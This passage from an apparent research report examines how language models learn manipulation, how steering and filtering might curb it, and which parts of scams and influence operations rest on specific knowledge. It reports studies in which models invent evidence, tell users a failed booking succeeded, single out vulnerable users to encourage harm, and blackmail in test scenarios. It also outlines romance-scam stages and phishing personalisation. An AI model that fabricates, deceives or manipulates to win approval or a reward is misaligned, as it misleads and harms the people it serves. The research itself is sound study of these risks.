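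Steering along a direction that affects behaviour may change more than intended. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a probe could predict moderately well whether a model would agree with the user, before the model had written anything. Given one case of agreement and one of disagreement, the probe ranked them correctly 81% of the time. But the effect of steering the model away from agreement was not specific to sycophancy. This is a serious drawback because users are often right, and a model that disagrees with them more often in general isn't more honest.

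Several directions inside a model may also affect the same behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared a vector built from sycophantic and honest answers with ready-made vectors for playing various roles, and some of the ready-made ones reduced sycophancy about as well. So the sycophancy vector doesn't seem to mark the one place where a model stores sycophancy.

Steering can still be useful. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) used probes for what a model assumes about its user, such as that the user wants emotional support. Steering along the probe directions made the model less sycophantic by changing these assumptions. But a model that stops assuming people want comfort may also be colder to those who do.

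### An attempt to turn manipulation down

Sycophancy is related to manipulation but is not the same thing. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) tested manipulation more directly. They had Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, respond to 140 statements from personality questionnaires, once in the role of a manipulative person and once in the role of a kind one. They then used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Rathi and Radford used to identify medical words, to find the features that differed most between the two roles. The top three were labelled "Manipulation and control", "Disregard for societal expectations" and "Acting without consequences".

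They turned these features up and down together and gave the model a series of questionnaires. The table also shows the results of leaving the features alone and telling the model in a prompt that it was deeply Machiavellian.

| Measure | Normal | Features up | Features down | Machiavellian prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark traits the model reported in itself (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 3.31 | 2.51 | 4.66 |
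| Dark choices in described situations (1 to 5) | 1.38 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 4.83 |
| Serious harms endorsed for little benefit (%) | 20 | 48 | 40 | 40 |
| Understanding of others' emotions (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.27 |

Turning the features up made the model more likely to exploit people, for example by taking credit for a team's work. Turning them down hardly changed its choices in the described situations, and it endorsed twice as many serious harms as before. Its self-rated Machiavellianism fell from 3.00 to 2.64, but its self-rated narcissism rose, so its overall rating of its own dark traits barely changed. A developer who checked only the Machiavellianism score would have thought the intervention was working.

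The choices had little room to improve, because the normal model already scored 1.38 on a scale that starts at 1. A model that often manipulated people might have given a clearer result. The figures also come from five runs per condition and from short questionnaire answers, which are quite different from manipulating a real person.

Berg and Lulla found that none of this changed the model's scores for deception, and concluded that exploitation and deception may depend on separate mechanisms. If so, a developer who removed one form of manipulation could leave another intact. But the evidence is thin, consisting of two items about described situations and a game in which the model chooses which message to send to a trusting partner. The model's choices in the game stayed the same even with the Machiavellian prompt, so the game may be a poor test of whether the model will lie.

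Choosing features by their labels worked less well. When the two researchers searched for words such as "Machiavellian" and "narcissistic" and amplified the three best matches, the model's self-reported traits became darker but its choices did not. The feature labelled "Machiavellian concepts" may only detect mentions of the subject. The prompt had a much stronger effect than either set of features, which again suggests that anyone who can write instructions for a model can bring out manipulative behaviour without changing its internals.

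Failing to find a direction doesn't prove that the trait is gone either. Zeng and colleagues looked for directions for 53 traits in two models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any evil answers, so the usual method had nothing to average and produced no direction. They extracted one from a retrained version of the model and added it to the original, which then showed the trait, although some refusals remained in its reasoning. They also tried traits that a psychologist had judged undesirable in a therapist, such as reassuring a patient too early. Most were weak in the models' normal behaviour, but steering elicited them.

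### Guilt and fear as concepts that a model needs

Some of the eight cues depend on concepts that no developer would want to remove. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who feel it. They averaged the model's activity over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and filtered out patterns that also appear in emotionally neutral text.

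The guilt direction made words such as "conscience" and "shame" more likely, and the fear direction did the same for "panic" and "terror". Steering the model along emotion directions also changed how often it flattered users and, in test scenarios, how often it used blackmail.

According to Sofroniew and colleagues, a model would learn the concepts behind two of the most common manipulative cues from almost any human writing, because predicting what people will say next often requires knowing how they feel. A frustrated customer, for example, writes a different letter from a satisfied one. The directions also activate on ordinary requests for help. In one of the team's test messages, a user felt terrible about going to a party instead of calling their mother on her birthday. The message never mentions guilt, but it activated the guilt direction. Removing the guilt concept might leave a model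 unable to make this user feel worse, but the model would probably also be unable to help them apologize.

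## How models learn manipulation from success alone

Even if a developer removes the texts that describe or demonstrate manipulation and keeps only the concept of guilt, a language model can still work out manipulative tactics for itself if it is rewarded for changing people's minds. People also learn many of these tactics without instruction, as when a small child finds that crying gets him a biscuit.

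### The training loop

Training a model to persuade by reinforcement learning takes four steps, which the developer repeats many times:

1. The model argues for a position in a conversation with a listener, usually another language model.
2. The listener reports how strongly it believes the position before and after.
3. The change in belief becomes the reward.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the arguments that earned high rewards more likely.

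One common algorithm, GRPO, runs several conversations from the same starting point and scores each against the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is the reward for conversation i, r̄ is the average reward and s is the standard deviation. Suppose four conversations earn 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The average is 0.4, so the last conversation gets a score of about +1.7 and the others get negative scores. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the last conversation more likely, whether it succeeded through a good argument or a lie.

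Because the model makes its own attempts, it isn't limited to copying examples. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, points out that a model can by chance find a strategy that appears in no demonstration, and that training will reinforce that strategy if it scores well.

### Forged evidence at the Old Bailey

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested what models learn from this loop, using a game based on trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. One model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to convince another model, the juror, that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor is given a fixed list of evidence, so any other evidence it cites is invented.

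A neutral juror starts with a 0.5 probability of guilt. A stubborn one starts at 0.1 and has instructions to discount weak arguments. The team trained prosecutors on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. The reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1·f,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial belief, μ₃ is its belief after the third turn and f is a score for using the right format. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward took no account of honesty.

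After 100 training steps, the prosecutors were much more persuasive. With the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion weights (Qwen3-4B) and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion (Qwen3-8B). A juror who starts 10% sure of guilt is 96% sure after a shift of 0.86. Invented claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six. The smaller model invented evidence in nearly every game after training against the stubborn juror, and in 73% of games after training against the neutral one.

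In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first turn, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45, citing the lack of an eyewitness or a confession. The trained prosecutor then produced a note in one defendant's handwriting that read "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described surveillance video from a public house, which could not have existed because the trial took place no later than 1913.

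After training, both models also invented substantially more claims in two settings they had not been trained on, and the larger model's count more than doubled. In one setting, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy.

The juror was unusually easy to deceive because its instructions said that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that any evidence it revealed was true. Forgery would work less well against a listener who could check the evidence, but many real listeners can't, such as a buyer who hasn't seen the house.

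Another model did the counting, and human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on forbidden strategies in a sample of 30 games. The reviewers saw the verdicts before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. But comparing a claim with a list of evidence is also much easier than deciding whether an appeal to guilt is fair.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell when they were making things up. They asked the prosecutor model whether each of its invented claims was true, sometimes in a fresh conversation and sometimes in the middle of the trial. The models became worse at spotting the inventions later in training, even though the inventions had become easier to spot. They also did worse in the middle of the trial than in a fresh conversation. So some of the inventions were probably mistakes that the model didn't detect, and training reinforced them because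 they worked.

### What it took to reduce the fabrication

Knowing the rules did little to stop this. The team gave the prosecutors definitions of 31 permitted strategies and 11 forbidden ones, including false information, threats and telling the juror what to believe. The prosecutors used somewhat fewer forbidden strategies at first, but soon went back to them when the reward depended only on the juror's belief. They sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a strategy was forbidden, then used it. Training them on clean examples beforehand helped more, but that effect also faded.

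Teaching the models to recognise invented evidence didn't help much either. They became almost perfectly accurate at this, but they used about as many forbidden strategies as before.

Changing the reward worked better. The team subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden strategy that the checking model found:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1·f − 0.3·(number of forbidden strategies used).

The table shows how the smaller and larger models changed during training against the stubborn juror. The rows with a penalty cover 200 steps instead of 100, and their prompts also included the list of rules. The comparison with the first row is rough because the starting prompts differed.

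| Training | Forbidden strategies per game | Shift in the juror's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for belief alone | Up more than 25% in both | +76% / +132% |
| With penalty | −57% / −55% | +27% / +26% |
| With penalty, after clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −72% / −61% | +31% / +49% |

The best remedy kept roughly two-fifths of the gain in persuasion. It reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion, so false claims remained harder to prevent. The permitted strategies included appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure and a sense of shortage. A prosecutor could therefore avoid every penalty and still use tactics that other researchers count as manipulative.

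### Persuasion by choosing what to reveal

A persuader can gain from controlling information without lying. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion. In the basic model, a sender commits to a rule for what to reveal, and a receiver who knows the rule updates their beliefs correctly.

Suppose a dealer has 100 used cars, of which 30 are good, and a buyer will take a car only if the chance that it's good is at least 50%. With no further information the chance is 30%, so the dealer sells nothing. An inspection that identified every bad car would let him sell the 30 good ones. He can do better by choosing a lenient inspection that passes every good car and a fraction q of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a car is good if it passes is

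P(good | pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This equals 50% when q is 3/7, so 30 of the 70 bad cars pass. The dealer sells 60 cars, half of them bad, to buyers who know exactly how lenient the inspection is. The buyers' beliefs are correct on average, because 60% of the cars have a 50% chance of being good and the other 40% have no chance, which gives the original 30%.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to design a persuasion game based on real debates. The persuader tries to move a listener along a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. They trained a model with 3 billion weights by reinforcement learning, and the average distance it moved the listener in three rounds rose from 0.21 points to 0.38. It also became more persuasive to two listeners it hadn't trained with, so it hadn't merely learned one listener's weaknesses.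 The much larger DeepSeek-R1 still did far better, moving the listener 1.27 points without this training.

Across the models Cheng and You tested, the most common strategies were giving evidence, establishing credibility and describing the impact of a decision. This agrees with the British experiments, in which information accounted for much of the persuasion. But Cheng and You sorted messages by type of appeal, and didn't establish whether the evidence was true.

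The theory assumes that the sender follows the rule it has announced. The Old Bailey jurors made a similar assumption about the evidence, but the game allowed the prosecutor to invent more. A developer who wants only honest persuasion has to enforce that assumption during training, because the reward does not enforce it.

### Rewards at every turn

A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't identify which remark changed the listener's mind. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, gave the persuader credit turn by turn. After each reply, they made a temporary copy of the conversation and asked the listener three yes-or-no questions. These were whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was being persuasive, and whether it felt more open to the proposal. They scored each answer as the probability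 of "yes" minus the probability of "no". If Bₜ is the average score after turn t, the reward for that turn is

rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2.

The persuader earned a separate reward for the listener's final decision, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, adjusted for the quality of its strategy. The persuader had 4 billion weights, and the listeners had hidden reasons to resist, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of pressure. On 120 new scenarios, the trained model won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without this training. When the persuader trained without the turn-by-turn reward, it won full acceptance 35.8% of the time. With only the turn-by-turn reward, it did so 19.2% of the time, because it made listeners more receptive without getting them to commit.

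The trained model usually began by asking about the listener's concerns, then offered a concrete plan and asked for a decision. Both a doctor and a swindler could sensibly use this approach. The prompt given to every persuader already advised it to "diagnose first", and training made the model much better at following that advice. The reward didn't penalize manipulation, although Liu, Shen and colleagues suggest that a question about whether the listener feels pressured could be used to add a penalty.

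### Sales, votes and approval

Developers may also teach a model to manipulate without trying to make it persuasive. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. One chatbot helped people book travel, but its booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

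In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as drug use, and only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change.

Williams and colleagues then used another model to filter out conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but the booking chatbot switched from lying to a subtler tactic, trying to talk people out of travelling. In the support conversations, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful replies, yet the chatbot still learned to give such replies from the borderline cases that remained. Filtering examples therefore may not prevent a behaviour that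 the reward still favours.

Competition can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with about 8 billion weights each to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the model trained on the winner. In one variant of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

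Although the models were instructed to be truthful, that version made the messages worse on nine of ten measures of harmful content, often by a small amount. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in one model's social media posts, which rose 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The other model's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches by one of the models. The participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Misrepresentation in that model's pitches had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%, so lies can't explain much of the preference. Its training had mostly taught it to write pitches that people liked better.

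### Listeners that are not people

Apart from that test, these experiments measured success on simulated listeners. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of persuasive arguments with what had changed people's minds, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and to whether an argument stayed on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. Training against such a listener might favour a forged document over an appeal to loneliness, even if the appeal would work better on a person.

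Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built the Old Bailey game to study this gap. Large models update their beliefs roughly according to Bayes' rule, while people often depart from it. One common departure is to move only part of the way from the old belief:

new belief = χ · old belief + (1 − χ) · Bayesian belief.

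A car buyer believes there is a 30% chance that a car is good, and should raise that to 50% when the car passes inspection. If χ is 0.5, the buyer moves only to 40% and doesn't buy. To sell to this buyer, the dealer needs an inspection that justifies a belief of 70%, so it can pass only 12 bad cars instead of 30. Cheng and colleagues found that training small models against a variety of such listeners made them 2.5% to 12% more persuasive than training against purely Bayesian ones.

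Better simulations would therefore probably produce more persuasive models. A company with many users could also train models on real reactions. In the British experiments, a reward model trained on conversations with people made small models more persuasive.

### Amplification or discovery

All the persuaders in these experiments had learned from ordinary text, which is full of lies, threats and flattery. The experiments show that rewarding success can amplify manipulation, but not that a model could discover it without such examples. The Old Bailey prosecutors invented about one claim per game before they were rewarded for success. The travel chatbot behaved well almost all the time at first, but its developers had trained it to avoid harmful behaviour, and the text it had learned from still described such behaviour.

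The starting rate matters because training can only reinforce what the model tries. If a tactic appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in N conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Over 10,000 conversations, a tactic that occurs in one conversation per thousand is almost certain to appear, while one that occurs in one per million has about a 1% chance of appearing.

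Studies of mathematics and other reasoning mostly point towards amplification. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning teaches a model which of the strategies it saw in pretraining to use on each problem, and *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) finds the same small set of strategies in pretrained models of three sizes. In the experiments in *What Broke & Why*, training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts by about three, so the model became more reliable without becoming able to solve more problems.

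*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gives some evidence that reinforcement learning can build strategies a model didn't already have, provided the model has suitable parts to build from. The study varied how often the pretraining data joined simple steps into longer procedures. Models that had seen enough of these procedures combined the steps into new strategies during reinforcement learning. Models that had seen about as many steps, but less often in sequence, did much worse.

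Manipulation uses many ordinary skills. A model that can describe a real note can also describe one that doesn't exist, and it will sometimes do so by mistake. Rewarding the model for being believed could turn such mistakes into a habit, even if it had never read about forgery. A long romance scam seems harder to learn from reward alone, because the swindler may have to spend weeks gaining the victim's trust before asking for money, and none of the early steps brings a reward.

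An experiment could separate discovery from amplification:

1. Train one model from scratch on ordinary text, one on text without examples or descriptions of manipulation, and one on text from which the researchers have removed the same amount at random.
2. Sample many thousands of conversations from each model before any training in persuasion, to check that the filtered model really starts with almost no manipulation.
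3. Train all three with the same reward for changing a listener's belief. The listener should be an ordinary model that manipulation can influence.
4. Count manipulative tactics throughout the training, and test the finished models on people who have agreed to take part.

If the filtered model ended up using the same tactics, it would have discovered them itself, and the number of conversations it needed would measure how much protection the filter gave. If it became persuasive without them while the other two models became manipulative, that would be good evidence that filtering works. Comparing it with the model trained on randomly reduced text would rule out the possibility that the filtered model avoided manipulation only because it had less text to learn from.

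Manipulation is hard to filter out of training data because people disagree about what counts as it and fiction is full of examples. Researchers could start with one easily defined tactic, such as inventing a deadline, and train small models on artificial stories in which every deadline is real.

Developers can't rely on a model already in use remaining ignorant of manipulation, because anyone able to train it further can reward it when its arguments succeed. Restoring deleted knowledge of biology, by contrast, takes scarce specialist text. Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutors on four high-end chips and used two more to run the juror and the checking model. For material, they needed a collection of old trials and a juror that could be persuaded.

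## Which parts of an influence operation or a scam rest on specific knowledge

A persuasive model is only one part of an influence operation. Operators also have to choose an audience, set up accounts, get the messages in front of people and keep the platforms from taking them down. Some of the know-how for these tasks is written down for a particular kind of campaign, and of everything a persuader draws on, it looks most like a laboratory protocol. Two well-documented cases suggest where operators need such know-how and where they get it.

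### Electricity bills and false romance

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign that OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", run by ChatGPT users it banned. The users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising household electricity bills. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the results with links to real news stories. The team also used ChatGPT to polish its work reports, which explained how to build believable accounts and avoid detection. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread much beyond its own accounts.

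*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. In the romance-baiting scams it describes, the swindler poses as a friend or lover for weeks or months, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment platform. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

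The table divides both cases into stages. The last column gives the answers to the four questions of the separability test, in order: whether the knowledge has an identifiable source, whether it can be removed without harming other abilities, whether it is hard to relearn, and whether it is hard to supply or rediscover. These answers are judgements, since neither study tested removing anything from a model.

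| Stage | Data centre campaign | Romance scam | What it mainly needs | Separability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the audience | Americans worried about electricity bills | Lonely people with money | Facts about a place or group, general psychology | No, no, no, no |
| Inventing personas | Ordinary Americans | An attractive, successful stranger | General psychology | No, no, no, no |
| Writing | Comments and comic strips | Weeks of friendly chat, partly from scripts | General language | No, no, no, no |
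| Distributing | Fake accounts, hashtags, plans for advertising | Mass texts and dating profiles | Accounts, money, some tradecraft | Partly, partly, no, no |
| Avoiding removal | Planning around the platforms' checks | Moving the chat to a private app | Specialised tradecraft | Partly, mostly, perhaps, only for beginners |
| Measuring the effect | Trying out topics, formats and audiences | Quotas, and dropping unpromising victims | Ordinary marketing and office skills | No, no, no, no |

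Choosing an audience takes facts that are easy to find. The data centre team worked from a regional newspaper's report on electricity prices. In the scam, the victims supply the facts. One survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to find out a person's job, family background, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue.

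The personas require even less specific knowledge. Another survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, which the gang had chosen because most men wouldn't ask about it in detail. A model could invent such a character from the novels in its training data.

Distribution overlaps with ordinary advertising, and much of the rest of it is buying accounts, which a model can't do through knowledge alone. Avoiding removal by platforms is the only part that depends mainly on know-how honest people rarely need.

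### The language of extremist movements

A particular extremist movement's writings are a more promising target for a filter, because they are full of names, slogans and allusions that hardly occur elsewhere. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) found that GPT-3 had picked up a good deal of this material in pretraining. Without any examples in the prompt, it gave mostly correct answers to detailed questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory and the Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi group.

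The model's answers about QAnon were neutral at first. Two researchers then put three slanted questions and answers in the prompt, and it answered the same questions as a believer would. Given some posts from Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum, it continued the discussion in the members' style. A few lines in the prompt were enough to supply the slant, so filtering the pretraining data could have removed only the facts the model learned from it.

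In earlier work, the same researchers had to train GPT-2 further on a collection of real extremist manifestos before it could write convincing ones. This took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer. Everything the model wrote afterwards sounded like a manifesto, so it had learned one style rather than a movement's whole culture. Still, the short training suggests that relearning would take little time and computing power for anyone who has the texts, as members of a movement do. Filtering such texts out of the training data would mainly hinder outsiders who wanted to imitate a movement. It might also make the model harder to steer away from abuse, as removing 4chan posts did.

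Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested propaganda written by GPT-3 on readers and put much of what the model needed in the prompt. They took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. About 24% of Americans who had read no article agreed with the main point, compared with about 44% of those who had read GPT-3's version and about 47% of those who had read the original. The gap between GPT-3's version and the original closed when a person improved the prompts or threw out the weaker articles.

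GPT-3 needed no knowledge of these campaigns, because the prompt supplied both the message and the style. This is a clear failure on the fourth question of the test. The experiment doesn't show how well a model trained without any propaganda would do, since GPT-3's training data surely included plenty.

Later operators seem to have needed less specific knowledge. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on the messaging service Telegram. The user pasted in an article that accused Germany of building up influence in Moldova and asked for a set of comments about it. Three Telegram channels then posted comments from the set. The same user asked how elections work in Burundi and Cameroon, information found in any encyclopedia.

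### Manuals, scripts and evasion

Internal manuals for running fake accounts would be the ideal thing to delete, but most are probably not in the training data because their owners keep them private. In the documented cases, the operators gave the model their own manuals.

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations". The progress reports mentioned more than 100 tactics, from flooding critics' discussions with irrelevant posts to forging documents. In another operation, which defended a Russian man accused of leading a cult in Argentina, a user in Pakistan asked the model to help carry out instructions he or she had received for running the fake accounts. A colleague used the model to translate a different set of instructions into English. A model with no knowledge of such documents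 could still have done this work, because it consisted of reading, editing and translating text that the users pasted in.

The user linked to Chinese law enforcement also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. The request already contained a six-part plan. ChatGPT refused, but a couple of weeks later the user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The campaign had a plan, but the posts that OpenAI could find had almost no audience.

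Gressel and colleagues also put the playbook in the prompt in their romance scam experiment. For a week, 22 volunteers each exchanged messages with two partners they believed were people. One was a language model that added small typing errors and delayed its replies. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partners with 18%.

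Both sides had the same kind of plan, so the plan can't easily explain the model's advantage. Volunteers described the model as a good listener, and most of them sent it far more messages than they sent their human partner. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, since the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the two sides recommended different apps. But the volunteers praised qualities that developers want in an ordinary assistant.

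Another problem is that a filter has to recognise scam scripts. Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 250 conversations for each of several kinds of scam, then ran commercial safety filters on them. The table gives the share each filter flagged.

| Conversations | Llama Guard 3 (%) | OpenAI's moderation tool (%) | Google's Perspective (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
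| Romance scams, before any request for money | 2.0 | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The filters flagged only a few romance conversations, and those by mistake. One filter flagged an affectionate joke about somebody's awkwardness as harassment. OpenAI's and Google's tools mainly check for abusive language, so it isn't surprising that they missed fraud. Llama Guard does check for fraud, and it flagged the scams that contain threats and demands for payment. A developer who filtered training data would probably get similar results, and could remove the tax scams but leave in the romance scams. These conversations were invented, though, and a classifier trained on real romance scams might do better.

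Methods for evading a particular platform's checks are the best candidate for removal. They are narrow, few honest users want them, and they go out of date when the platform changes its system. Methods that still work should also be scarce, since publishing them helps the platform block them. Someone with no experience might therefore struggle to replace what a developer had removed from a model.

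Less of the work rests on specific knowledge than one might expect. Much of the data centre team's long report on Facebook dealt with groups, pages, hashtags and advertising, which guides for small businesses also explain. Some concealment takes only skill at writing. The Russian operators behind the fake expert institute told ChatGPT to hide any sign in the language that they were Russian, and other operators removed the dashes that readers associate with AI. A developer could hardly remove a model's ability to follow such instructions.

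### Catalogues for defenders

Some know-how about influence operations is public because defenders need it. The DISARM framework is an open catalogue of the tactics used in these operations, modelled on one that computer security teams use for hackers' methods. It divides an operation into planning, preparation, execution and assessment. For each phase, it lists operators' goals, such as making a source look legitimate, and techniques for reaching them, such as inventing an expert. Each technique has a number and a short description, so analysts investigating different campaigns can describe them in the same terms. A companion list suggests countermeasures.

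A filter could easily find this catalogue by its numbers and unusual vocabulary, but removing it would achieve little. The entries mostly name and describe techniques without explaining how to carry them out, and anyone can download the catalogue and paste it into a prompt. Removing it would most hurt analysts who use models to sort through suspicious posts.

OpenAI's reports contain similar material. The February 2026 report divides scams into the "ping" (making first contact), the "zing" (stirring up emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money). This breakdown is useful to a bank training its staff, but a scammer would learn little from it.

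### Private details and phishing

Phishing often depends on facts about the target, such as where she works and with whom. A developer could try to keep private people's details out of the training data, and privacy is a good reason to do so. But the phishing experiments suggest that this would do little against phishing, because the details used in them came from outside the training data.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. For the personalised emails, their program started with only the recipient's email address. It searched the web for the address, downloaded the first five results and used a language model to pick out information about that person. Other models then wrote a profile and an email. All were general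 models that the team ran on its own computers, without training them for the task.

About 3.9% of people clicked the link in a generic email, whether a person or a model had written it. The rate was 10.0% for emails personalised by models, which cost about three cents each, and 24.2% for emails personalised by hand. The click rate was highest among people with a small or moderate amount of information about them online, rather than those with the most.

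*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which models did about as well as human experts. Phishing emails were sent to 101 people, and the click rates were 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked and improved. With about 25 people in each group, each of the higher figures could be off by some 20 points in either direction. The participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which would have made them more likely to click. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the automated emails were written for each recipient, so the experiment did not test whether models or experts personalise better.

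Here too, the tool gathered its facts from the web, and they were accurate and useful for 88% of the participants. The researchers also included well-known published psychological principles of influence, such as authority and scarcity, in the prompt.

Correct details help an attacker. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers about their jobs and had GPT-4o write phishing emails with different amounts of this information. The workers said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when the model had only their workplace, and 43.0% of the time when it also had their name, title, duties, a colleague's name and a shared project. They knew the emails were fake, so these figures don't predict what they would do with a real one.

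They commented that an email seemed genuine when it fitted their daily routine, and that a wrong detail gave it away, as when one asked for lesson plans from a person who doesn't write any. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) similarly found that, among emails based on public social media posts, people tended to be less suspicious of the better personalised ones (a correlation of −0.49).

A model that relied on its memory for the specific details of a scam or influence operation would often get them wrong, and the mistakes would alert the target. An attacker therefore has good reason to look these details up on the web or in a company's directory, where unlearning can't remove them.

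### What AI added to real operations

The clearest gain for operators is in language. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate, to adjust the tone of rough drafts and to draft replies based on the chat so far. According to OpenAI, scammers posing as American law firms used ChatGPT mostly for translation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a gang that offered fake jobs to people in Eastern Europe and asked Claude to rewrite its clumsy English as a native speaker would.

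A mistake by the operators of the fake expert institute shows why such knowledge matters. An article on their website, written without ChatGPT, referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", so OpenAI concluded that someone had machine-translated the article from a Slavic language.

AI also lets an operation produce more posts, but that alone doesn't bring readers. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement recorded more than 50,000 posts by one unit on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments. In the Rybar case, a single prompt produced seven posts, and OpenAI traced six of them to different accounts on X. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The difference in followers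 is a much likelier explanation for that gap than any difference in the writing.

New methods are rarer. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told WPTV that operators mostly have "new tools to do the same old job". One exception is a commercial service that Anthropic found, which ran more than 100 fake accounts for political clients in several countries. It used Claude to write comments and to decide whether each account should like, share, answer or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though none of their posts went viral. Deciding whether an invented shopkeeper would share a post about fuel prices takes a sense of character and some knowledge of politics, so even this new method didn't depend on a playbook that a developer could have deleted from the model.

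Another exception is a romance scam in Cambodia, in which a chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist before people took over. Full automation was still uncommon when Gressel and colleagues interviewed insiders, who said that forced labour cost less than a model and that the gangs trusted only experienced staff with the final stage.

All of this evidence comes from operators who got caught or agreed to talk. Operators who run open models on their own computers are much harder to observe, and they may be using AI for planning more than the known cases suggest. The Chinese police reports mention experiments with two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

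## What removing a playbook would gain, and what a broader removal would cost

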